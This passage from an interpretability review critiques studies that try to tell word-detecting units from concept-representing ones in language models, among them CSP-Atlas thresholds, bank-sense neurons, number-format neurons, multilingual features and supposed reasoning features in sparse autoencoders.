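The paper reports these counts but does not list how small they are among its limitations. It would help to give the number of distinct coordinates and a separate fraction for each construct, and to repeat the extraction on new prompts to see how many of the ten reappear.

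### The effect of the threshold

At the lowest threshold, the layer 5 fraction was 30.4% for single-statement keywords and 9.0% for the others. At the highest threshold, the fractions were almost equal. Wilam describes the low-threshold figures as shares "by count" and the high-threshold figures as shares "by magnitude", but both are counts of coordinates and only the threshold differs.

One reason for this sensitivity is that the threshold also applies to the control prompts. A coordinate with an activation of 0.6 on loops and 0.4 on the control prompts is shared when ε is 0.1 but concept-only when ε is 0.5, although its response to the keyword has not changed. A coordinate with an activation of 3 on loops and 0.6 on the controls is shared at every threshold, although it responds five times as strongly to loops as to the controls.

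The consistency filter has a similar effect. Three of the five kinds of control prompt put the keyword in a string. If the 50 control prompts are evenly divided, a coordinate that responds only to those three kinds is active on 60% of the controls. It therefore belongs to B when C is 50% but not when C is 80%. At 80%, it is counted as concept-only if it is also active on the construct. This probably helps explain why the fraction for syntax keywords rises from 1.6% to 8.3% as C increases at the lowest threshold. A better rule would use a higher cutoff for the construct than for the controls, for example by requiring activity on at least 80% of the construct's prompts and on fewer than 20% of each kind of control prompt.

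On/off coding also discards information that the model uses. The quote type neuron of Gao and colleagues is positive on one kind of quotation mark and negative on the other, and a threshold on absolute value treats the two as the same. In their circuit for closing nested lists, one residual stream channel has distinct levels for code outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The model computes this value as an average over the preceding tokens, so it shrinks as the prompt gets longer and could fall below a fixed threshold for that reason alone. Comparing activations directly on construct and control prompts, for example with Cohen's d, would avoid both problems.

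Wilam presents the nine settings as evidence of stability because the ranking of constructs stays the same across them. The ranking may be stable, but that does not justify quoting any one percentage. The choice of threshold mattered more in *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026), which applied the method to two dense code models with about 7 billion parameters each. With ε at 0.001 the sets were trivially full, and at 0.1 the concept fractions were close to zero, so Wilam used 0.5, where a pattern emerged. The consistency filter removed nothing, because every coordinate that passed the threshold did so on all variations of a prompt. Wilam takes this as a sign of stable concept detectors, but coordinates that are always large, whatever the code, would give the same result.

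In Python, the single-statement keywords had a higher average concept fraction than the other syntax keywords in Qwen2.5-Coder (31.4% compared with 9.0%) but not in DeepSeek-Coder (14.4% compared with 15.1%).

### Coordinates that are active on all code

*CSP-Atlas* compares prompts that contain a construct with prompts that contain its keyword, but it has no baseline of ordinary code with neither. A coordinate that is active on all Python code would therefore count as shared, as if it responded to the keyword.

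This may have happened in layer 5, where there are 6 shared coordinates for 6 constructs, 23 for 18 and 36 for 34, or about one per construct. A single coordinate that is always active would produce nearly the same counts. If there is such a coordinate, removing it would leave the built-in objects with only two coordinates between them and raise the concept fractions of the other groups to 10/10 and 32/37, which would mean Wilam's headline figure is too low.

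The missing baseline can also make the fraction too high. Suppose a coordinate is active on any code that ends inside an indented block. It might be active on nearly all the prompts for `for`, `while` and `if`, but not on a one-line control such as `x = 42 # break`. It would then count as concept-only for many constructs.

The paper does not mention this problem among its limitations. Readers can partly check for it by counting how many of the 106 constructs each coordinate belongs to in the sets Wilam has released. Fixing it fully requires running ordinary code through the model and removing coordinates that are just as active there. Wilam added such a baseline in the later *Calibrated concept profiles*.

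### Reading at the last token

Wilam reads the last token because attention can move information from the whole prompt to that position. But the last tokens differ between the two kinds of prompt. A control may end in a closing bracket, a quotation mark or the keyword itself, while a loop usually ends with the last token of its body. A coordinate that responds to brackets or to the ends of statements can therefore separate the two sets without responding to the keyword or the construct.

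Single-statement keywords may also lead partly because they can be closer to the end of the prompt. A prompt for `break` can end with `break` if no other code follows, while a prompt for a loop ends some way after `for`. The model may represent both constructs equally well, but more of the signal may remain at the end of the `break` prompt.

According to the paper, reading only the last token may capture just part of the signal. Reading at the keyword, as the later study does, would make the positions comparable, but one control would have to be read one token later. At the token `break` in `breakdown_count = 5`, the model has not yet processed the rest of the name, so it may be unable to distinguish the name from a `break` statement. Another option is to keep reading at the last token but end every prompt with the same line of code, such as `y = 0`.

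### Output coordinates and missing ablations

The paper states that it covers only MLP outputs, not hidden layers or attention. A coordinate of the MLP output can stay inactive while the hidden-layer neurons that contribute to it respond. In a comparison by Arora and colleagues, circuits made of output coordinates were also far larger than circuits made of hidden-layer neurons. Recording the hidden-layer activations on the same prompts would be a simple fix, and it should work well in this model because each neuron writes to only a few coordinates.

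*CSP-Atlas* also includes no ablations, as Wilam concedes. Wilam reports in the follow-up that ablation confirmed the sets in the two dense models were functional, but this does not show that the sets in the sparse model are.

Gao and colleagues have already used two suitable tasks for the sparse model. In one, the model has to predict `in` after the variable of a `for` loop and a colon in a `while` loop. In the other, it has to indent the line after a `for` statement. A researcher could fix the concept-only coordinates for `for` at their averages and measure the error on both tasks. They should compare the result with that of ablating other coordinates that are equally active on loops, and also ablate the concept-only coordinates on comments and strings that contain `for`. If the error rises only on real loops, the concept-only coordinates probably help process loops rather than the word.

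### Control prompts for an English word

The same approach can work for a concept in ordinary language, but no parser can confirm that the concept is absent. Wilam lists what a natural-language version of the later method would need, including a list of concepts fixed without reference to the model, a tagger to identify how a word is used, and a separate definition for each word of when it is out of its role.

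This table uses the concept of a proposed law and the word "bill" as an example. Its first three sentences come from the materials of *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), and the others are invented.

| Sentence | Use of "bill" |
|---|---|
| Congress will vote on the new bill tomorrow. | The concept |
| Please pay the bill before you leave. | Another sense |
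| The duck's bill was bright orange. | Another sense |
| The word bill has four letters. | Mentioned as a word |
| Congress has no bill to vote on. | Negated |
| Congress will vote on the new budget tomorrow. | Word absent, topic kept |

Using a word in another sense is the closest equivalent of a keyword in a Python string, because the word appears without the concept. If the researcher reads activations at the word, the context that settles its meaning must come before it. "The duck's bill" works, but "The bill was bright orange" does not, because the model has only processed "The bill" when it reaches the word. Someone also needs to check each sentence, because in the same materials, two of the three sentences for "cabinet" use the furniture sense, and one of the sentences for "case" contains only "suitcase".

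A quotation shows the keyword without the concept only if it mentions the word rather than using it. In `She said "the bill will pass"`, "bill" still refers to a proposed law. Quotation marks can also change the token, because many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, and a word directly after a quotation mark has no such space. "The word bill has four letters" mentions the word and keeps the space. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists as an open question whether the difference between using and mentioning a word can be traced inside a model. A neuron that is active on mentions may be a word detector, or the model may not distinguish use from mention at that point.

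Negation is the least suitable of these controls because a sentence that denies something is still about it. "Congress has a bill to vote on" and "Congress has no bill to vote on" are both about proposed laws. A neuron for that topic should be active on both, while a neuron that represents the claim that a bill exists should be active only on the first. The researcher has to decide which of the two concepts to look for before choosing the prompts.

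Models do more than suppress a negated concept. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of prompts that differ only by a negation word. One negated prompt was "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models favored the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, although the negation shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time. In the two models studied closely, attention carries "not" to the position of the negated word, and the middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". These models also suppress the negated concept, but this effect is weaker. A gas neuron could therefore remain active after "not gas" even when the model has processed the negation correctly.

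A feature can also respond to the negation itself. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma-3-4B that responds to negation markers in several languages, and one in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to other tokens in negated contexts. Features like these would respond differently to "Helium is a gas" and "Helium is not a gas" without representing gas. The sentence "It is no secret that helium is a gas" helps to identify them because it contains a negation but still asserts that helium is a gas.

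The sentence about the budget has neither the word nor the concept but keeps the topic, so a neuron that is equally active there probably responds to Congress or to voting. Researchers should report the results for each kind of control separately, because an average over all the controls would hide differences between them. For example, a neuron that is active when a sentence describes "bill" as a word with four letters, but not when "bill" means a duck's beak, is hard to explain as a simple word detector.

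## Varying the word and the meaning separately

Control prompts like those in *CSP-Atlas* keep the keyword and remove the concept, so they can't show whether a unit would respond to the concept without the keyword. A two-by-two design also tests this, by comparing inputs that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa used this design to question a common argument for superposition. A neuron that is active for both a financial bank and a river bank may simply respond to the word "bank", but researchers may conclude that the network has packed two unrelated concepts into it.

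### Four kinds of sentence pair

Suppose the first sentence is "The loan came from her bank". The second can be any of these invented examples:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | He owes money to the bank. | They fished from the muddy bank. |
| Different word | He owes money to the lender. | They fished from the wooden pier. |

Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the activations of hidden-layer MLP neurons at the last token of the target word, and measured how similar they were in the two sentences, mainly by cosine similarity. They then calculated the lexical contribution ratio:

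R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

Each S is an average similarity, labeled by what the sentences share. The ratio is easiest to interpret if the two effects are additive. If sharing a word raises the similarity by w and sharing a meaning raises it by m, then R = (w − m) / (w + m). R is 1 if only the word matters, 0 if both matter equally, and −1 if only the meaning matters.

In LLaMA-2-70B, the similarity was 0.117 for pairs that share only a word and 0.076 for pairs that share only a meaning. The difference, 0.041, is 0.45 of the total range, so the range is about 0.09. If the two effects add up, sharing the word raises the similarity by about 0.066 and sharing the meaning raises it by about 0.025. The word then accounts for about 73% of the range, not 45%.

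Ait Hou and Hwa report that departures from additivity were below 0.04 in every model, which they consider small. But a departure close to 0.04 would be almost half of a range of 0.09, so the 73% is only a rough estimate.

### The word outweighs the meaning

The sentences came from SemCor, a corpus in which people have labelled the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses, and had about ten sentences per sense. Only 251 of the words had a usable synonym. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. The result also held in the three models they tested on Wikipedia sentences.

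The ratio fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last. If additivity holds, the word's share of the range fell from 87% to 65% across those layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, the ratio started at 0.91 and fell to 0.25.

A high starting value is unsurprising, because the same word usually has the same embedding in both sentences. The embeddings alone give a ratio of 0.71 in GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that the first layer has a higher ratio and conclude that the model does more than inherit the effect from the embeddings. But the margin is small, and by the second layer the ratio is 0.63, below that of the embeddings. A simpler explanation is that word form enters with the embedding and later layers gradually add information about meaning.

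The read position may also inflate the ratio. In "The bank was steep and muddy", the context comes too late for GPT-2 to use it at "bank". BERT and ELECTRA don't have this problem because they use the context on both sides. Their ratios fell lower, to 0.21 and 0.25, but stayed above zero in every layer, so the read position can't explain the whole effect.

### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

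To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated Cohen's d between a word's two senses, ignoring the sign. They called a neuron sense-selective if d was above 2, and sense-blind if d was below 0.5 and the neuron's activation was above the median.

In the four smallest models, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective, but the first layer of Pythia-1B reached 1.8%. Noise could produce a similar share. If activations were normally distributed and unrelated to sense, about 1.3% of neurons would have a d above 2 with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% with ten. The study used between 5 and 15 sentences per sense. Shuffling the sense labels would show how many neurons would count as selective by chance.

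A neuron that is equally active on all English text is also sense-blind, so a sense-blind neuron isn't necessarily a word detector either. SAE features have the same problem. In SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words blended the two senses. An SAE with four times as many features gave similar results.

One of the blended features is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature active on almost half of all inputs can't identify a particular word, though Ait Hou and Hwa describe this one as encoding word form. The 18–36% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of features that respond to word form.

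### Removing the neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa also mean-ablated each group of neurons in GPT-2 at the target word. They used 53 words and 142 neurons per group, and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well.

| Measure | Sense-A neurons removed | Sense-B neurons removed | Sense-blind neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense-A sentences | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
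| Change on sense-B sentences | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes. It averages 1.59 for the two selective groups. Ait Hou and Hwa emphasise that this is 6.6 times the value for sense-blind neurons. It is 5 times the value for random neurons overall, but only about twice the value for sense A.

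Removing the sense-A neurons raised perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.55, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64, a slightly larger change. A single random figure doesn't show how often a rise of 0.55 would occur by chance. The sense-B result is much stronger. Removing the sense-B neurons raised perplexity on sense-B sentences by 2.62, four times the largest random change, and left sense-A sentences almost unaffected.

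The distinction also seems to matter less in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as removing the other groups. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the factor was 1.2 to 2.1.

### A subspace for word form

Word form could also be encoded in directions that involve many neurons. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activations for a synonym from the average activations for the word, which should cancel most of the meaning. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these 62 differences vary most, and removed those directions from the activations. The gap in this table is the similarity from sharing a word minus the similarity from sharing a meaning.

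| Directions removed | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: ratio | Pythia-1B: gap | Pythia-1B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Twenty directions are less than 1% of the dimensions in either model, but removing them closes 61% of the gap between same-word and same-meaning similarity in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. The paper reports a reduction of 37–51%, but this is the fall in the ratio. It also describes same-word similarity as rising and same-meaning similarity as falling, which would widen the gap. The numbers fit only if the signs are reversed, which would mean that most of the change comes from synonyms becoming more alike.

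The main weakness is the small number of words. Sixty-two differences span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 directions deletes nearly all of the average differences between these words and their synonyms. If the gap was measured on the same words, it was almost bound to reverse. Ait Hou and Hwa also built a subspace from 393 pairs of words with similar embeddings. Its overlap with the original was 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 by chance, so the two are related but far from identical. Testing the 20 directions on new words would show how general they are.

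Other evidence also suggests that word form and meaning are partly separate, but in more than 20 dimensions. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) built two transformations of Llama-2-7b's activations, one from attention heads that copy exact tokens and one from heads that copy word meanings. With the meaning transformation, sums such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing" came out right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed activations. The token transformation worked better for changes in spelling, such as "coding − code + dance = dancing". Both still worked when cut to 256 of the 4,096 dimensions.

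The two kinds of head also affect the output differently. Feucht, Todd and colleagues showed in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) that a model without its token-copying heads paraphrases text it would otherwise copy word for word.

### Is the argument circular?

Ait Hou and Hwa used sense labels to choose the sense-blind neurons, so these neurons' failure to distinguish senses proves little. Ait Hou and Hwa offer three replies to this objection.

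First, they also looked for word detectors without using sense labels, by choosing neurons whose activation was steady across all of a word's sentences and different from their activation on other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. The 67.3% is not unusual, because about 55% of neurons unrelated to sense would have a d below 0.5 with five sentences per sense, and about 72% with ten. Requiring steady activation also tends to exclude selective neurons, because a neuron that responds to only one sense of "bank" is not steady across sentences that cover both senses.

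The second reply is that simple classifiers identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy from selective neurons, 68.9% from random ones and 41.9% from sense-blind ones. If the neurons were chosen and tested on the same sentences, the selection itself produces much of this difference. In a separate test on 20 words, accuracy was 83.6% from sense-blind neurons, not far below the 89.8% from selective ones. Many weak differences between neurons' responses to the two senses may therefore be enough, when combined, to identify the sense, unless always guessing the more common sense scores nearly as well.

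The third reply is the strongest because it concerns the model's own output. On sentences set aside for testing, GPT-2 favoured words that fit the correct sense 73% of the time. Removing selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while removing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point.

The circularity objection applies only to the classification of neurons. The finding that a shared word matters more than a shared meaning doesn't depend on that classification, because it comes from comparing whole patterns of activation. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Most of the neuron experiments used GPT-2, from 2019, and the newest models tested were from the LLaMA-2 family of 2023.

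### Numbers as digits and as words

A complementary test keeps the concept and changes its form. Numbers suit this test well because "17" and "seventeen" mean the same thing but share no characters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) includes such a test in an audit of 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters from five families.

The researchers gave each model the prompt "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40, and looked for neurons that are most active around a preferred number. They chose these neurons using digits only. They then presented the numbers as words and correlated each neuron's response curve for digits with its curve for words.

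| Models | Average correlation between formats |
|---|---|
| Llama, Phi and Mistral | 0.59–0.70 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.51 and 0.69 |
| Qwen | 0.01–0.64 |

Random neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so the baseline for comparison is this range rather than zero. These correlations may be so high because larger numbers tend to be longer in both formats. The number neurons had much higher correlations than the random ones in Phi, but only modestly higher ones in Ministral-8B. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds most strongly to numbers near 18 in both formats, with a correlation of 0.96.

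A high correlation is good evidence that a neuron responds to more than digit tokens, but the neuron may not respond equally strongly to both formats. A neuron that peaks at 4 on digits and 0.4 on words can have a correlation of 1. Comparing the size of the responses as well would reveal the difference.

Probes need a similar check, because a probe trained on two notations could learn each one separately, even if the model has no common code for both. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a probe trained on both decimal and scientific notation predicted a number's size almost perfectly from the activations of Mistral-7B (R² above 0.998). In a stricter test, probes trained on one notation and tested on the other generalised poorly, even within the same dataset.

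Wu and colleagues also show why selective neurons need testing on new inputs. In one representative model, the most concept-selective neurons had a standardised difference of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them, but only about 2 on new ones. Several concepts scored below the level for made-up concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa's sense-selective neurons had to pass a threshold of 2 on about ten sentences per sense, and their measured selectivity could shrink in the same way on new sentences.

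Fixing the most selective neuron at a high value damaged the output instead of making the model write about the concept. Adding a direction across many units worked better. The direction for Paris came from sentences that named the city and sentences that only described it, for example as the city with the Eiffel Tower. But Wu and colleagues scored its effect by the probability of words such as "Paris" and "French", so a direction that only promotes those words would also score well. When the direction was added at high strength, the model kept repeating "Parisian", much as GPT-2 Large repeated "bird". They suggest building the directions without names and scoring the effect without fixed words.

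### The same meaning in another language

Translation changes nearly every word but preserves the meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, using transcoder features as the units of analysis.

Of 27 features identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three circuits. Shared activity therefore overstates how much of the circuit is shared.

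Interventions gave stronger evidence. The researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" and added features for "synonym", which they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt. These features therefore work across languages, although the synonym features had to be six times as strong as normal.

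Alongside the features for size, many features at the token "small" seemed to be word detectors, responding to that word alone. Across a larger set of translated paragraphs, features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) found similar sharing even in models trained without English, so the sharing doesn't depend on English as an intermediate language.

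Overlap between translations also needs a baseline, because some features are active on almost any text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared sentences at the start and end of English and French paragraphs. Translated sentences shared more features at the end than at the start, while unrelated sentences shared fewer. Features active on all text can't explain this rise, so the model seems to build up a shared representation as it reads.

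Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated several kinds of form in Gemma-3-27B, a newer model than Ait Hou and Hwa used. Serbian is commonly written in both Latin and Cyrillic, so a sentence can change script while every word stays the same. Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of 300 sentences and their variants.

| What differs | Average Jaccard overlap |
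|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in two alphabets) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

If the two sentences have equal numbers of active features, an overlap of 0.39 means that they share about 56% of those features, compared with 23% for unrelated sentences. Meaning clearly matters, but the design has no pairs with the same words and different meanings, so it can't show whether wording or meaning matters more.

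This seems to conflict with the low overlap that Verma and colleagues found between native and romanised text. But they looked only at units selected for a particular language, while Karne included every active feature. Romanised Hindi is also probably much rarer in training data than either form of Serbian. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier study of 30 sentences, found that the overlap between the two Serbian scripts rose from 0.50 in a model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in one with 27 billion, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The larger model therefore depended less on script.

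Even features that respond to meaning can fail to activate when that meaning is expressed in an unfamiliar form. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing content, such as "political leaders". At layer 53, these features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Selecting features on English and Russian favours those languages, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts.

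### Interpreting the results for one neuron

Suppose a neuron is active when "bank" means a financial institution. Testing it on the river sense and on a synonym such as "lender" can give four results.

| River "bank" | "Lender" | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | It responds to the word "bank". |
| Inactive | Active | It responds to the financial concept. |
| Active | Active | It responds to both, or to most text. |
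| Inactive | Inactive | It responds to "bank" only in its financial sense, or to another cue in the original sentences. |

When a neuron is active in both tests, a researcher can use unrelated text to check whether it is active on almost everything. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) includes unrelated text as a baseline. If the neuron is inactive on "lender", the model may not have processed the concept correctly in that form, so a researcher should check this before concluding that the neuron is tied to a word. Testing one synonym is also not enough, since "bank" and "lender" both tend to appear near words like "loan".

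A neuron that responds only to the word can still contribute to an early step in representing the concept. The model receives tokens, so it has to recognise "bank" before it can use the context to choose a meaning. This fits both the falling ratio in GPT-2 and the language-specific early layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested the role of such detectors by deleting SAE features that respond to a single word and its variants. Early-layer deletions caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers after them as late-layer deletions did, but late-layer deletions affected the output more. The comparison exaggerates the role of early features because, in the 26-layer models they used, an early deletion has about seven times as many layers after it, and the deleted component stays missing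 from the residual stream even if no later layer would have used it.

A more direct test would ablate the early "bank" neuron and record a later neuron that responds to financial institutions. If the early neuron is a step towards the concept, ablating it should weaken the later neuron's response to sentences with "bank" but not to sentences with "lender".

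## Inserting cue words and paraphrasing them away

A researcher can separate the word "bank" from the idea of a financial institution by varying that one word. An abstract concept such as reasoning is harder to separate from its wording because dozens of expressions tend to accompany it, including "therefore", "let's see" and "wait". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used each unit's activations to find its likely cues. They then inserted those cues into text without reasoning, and had a language model rewrite reasoning text to remove them.

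Their units are SAE features. Earlier studies had compared feature activations on a model's written-out reasoning (its "trace") with those on other text, and interpreted the features that differed most as representing reasoning. But traces also differ from other text in vocabulary and style.

### Three criteria and a loose contrast

Ma and colleagues call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

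- **Specificity:** it is reliably active on reasoning in many domains, and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not become active on text that has the typical phrases of reasoning but no reasoning.
- **Semantic invariance:** its activation stays stable when the vocabulary, tone or style changes but the logic doesn't.

Reasoning here includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberate planning.

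They chose candidate features by comparing activations on reasoning texts with activations on comparison texts. The reasoning texts were traces for either hard mathematics problems or general questions, and the comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and academic writing. They cut 1,000 texts of each kind to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. The candidates were the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d, excluding any below 0.3. The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

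The two sets differ in topic and format as well as in reasoning, so candidates found with this contrast could easily be responding to cues. The first 64 tokens of many traces contain little more than a restatement of the problem, which may be why several candidates respond to openings such as "Okay, so I need to". A closer comparison would use the same model's direct answers to the same questions.

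Few of the candidates seem to meet even the first criterion. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features, depending on the model and layer. That is far above the 0.6 expected by chance, but most candidates from one domain were not in the other's top 100.

### Inserting the most activating tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by its average activation on them, and did the same for sequences of two and three tokens. They then compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 into which they had inserted some of the highest-ranked tokens.

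They tried eight ways of inserting cue tokens. Four used three single tokens, which they put at the start, scattered through the text, swapped in for random words or added as a comma-separated list. The other four inserted two bigrams or one trigram, in some cases to keep a token in its usual context. Three tokens are about 5% of a 64-token text.

The largest d among the eight determined the feature's class:

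| Class | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or 0.05 and above |

The conference version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* covers 22 configurations. In the 14 main ones, 45% to 90% of candidates fell into one of the first three classes. In the other eight, which add older models and different ways of ranking candidates, 43% to 96% did.

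A preprint from January 2026 gives a breakdown by class. Of 1,375 candidates in its main configurations, 49% were token-driven, 16% partially, 19% weakly, and 16% context-dependent. The conference version has somewhat smaller effects, with an average d of 0.97 instead of 1.12 and a range of 45–90% instead of 59–94%, so the strongest class has probably shrunk. The classes also vary a great deal between models, as these percentages from the preprint show:

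| Model and reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (layer 17), mathematics | 65 | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama 8B, mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama 8B, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 2B, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The headline range includes weak effects. At a d of 0.2, two normal distributions overlap by 92%. Requiring a d of at least 0.5 lowers the share of responsive candidates from 89% to 74% in the first row and from 43% to 8% in the last. The claim that a few words account for most candidates is therefore well supported for the Gemma 3 configuration in the first row but poorly supported for Gemma 2.

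Taking the strongest of eight results also pushes features into higher classes. A feature with a d of 0.9 for one kind of insertion and 0.1 for the other seven counts as token-driven. Chance is not the main reason for the shift, because with 500 texts per set, the standard error of d is about 0.06, and a feature that doesn't respond to any of the insertions would exceed 0.2 less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts. In one configuration in the preprint, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of features. Models often process the first few tokens of a text unusually, so some of this effect may come from the position. Reporting each kind of insertion separately, and inserting random tokens in the same places, would show how much.

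Ma and colleagues write that inserting cue words raises activations to the level seen on real reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the mean rose from 417 to 550, compared with 558 on reasoning text, which closes 94% of the gap. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, which closes 36% of the gap. A few features with very large activations seem to dominate the mean, while the typical feature responds to the cue words but more strongly to reasoning text.

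That difference matters for the most serious objection, that a feature may respond to both the cue and the concept. For example, a feature might average 1 on ordinary text, 3 on ordinary text with "therefore" inserted, and 6 on reasoning that never uses the word. With a standard deviation of 2, inserting the word gives a d of 1, so the feature is classified as token-driven even though it responds much more strongly to reasoning. Ma and colleagues would have missed this response because they tested paraphrases only on the context-dependent features.

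They describe their definition as intentionally strict, and its second criterion excludes such a feature. Excluding it makes sense for someone who wants a monitor, since the feature would give false alarms. But "token-driven" is too strong a description of what the feature represents. The insertions show that a few words are enough to raise the activation, but not whether reasoning would raise it too.

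### Counterexamples from a language model

The context-dependent features may still respond to a subtler pattern, such as a sentence structure. To check for this, Ma and colleagues used a second language model (Gemini 3 Pro in the preprint) on up to 20 features per configuration.

1. The second model receives the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts, and proposes what the feature detects.
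2. It writes five texts that have this pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating traces that avoid the pattern.
3. The researchers run these through the original model. A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeds half its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below a tenth of that threshold.
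4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, and stops early once there are three valid counterexamples of each kind.

For a feature with a maximum of 600, a false positive needs an activation above 300 and a false negative one below 30.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on the "I" in "First, I need to". It was just as active when the speaker needed to wipe a table as when the speaker was planning a calculation. It was inactive on a paraphrase of the calculation that had a different opening but used the same subtraction to find how many stamps Lily has left.

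In the preprint, none of the 196 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria, and the second model's confidence was high for 177 of these verdicts. The preprint accepted any reasoning that avoided the pattern as a false negative, so a feature for algebra could have failed on a text about train times. The conference version uses a much fairer test, requiring paraphrases of traces that had activated the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used closely similar negative sentences to challenge explanations of features.

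Some of the counterexamples are questionable. In one of the texts "without reasoning", the speaker works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. The definition of reasoning includes deliberate planning like this, so a reasoning feature should be active there. Other texts are paraphrases that should preserve the reasoning but lose it. One reduces a plan for answering a question about AI ethics to a statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. Ma and colleagues reviewed the counterexamples by hand, but judges who didn't know the activations would be a better safeguard.

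SAE features also fail to activate on paraphrases for causes unrelated to reasoning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 features with a clear interpretation were active on at most half of their new texts. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged 83% of other real examples to be indistinguishable. Features in wider SAEs activated less reliably on average.

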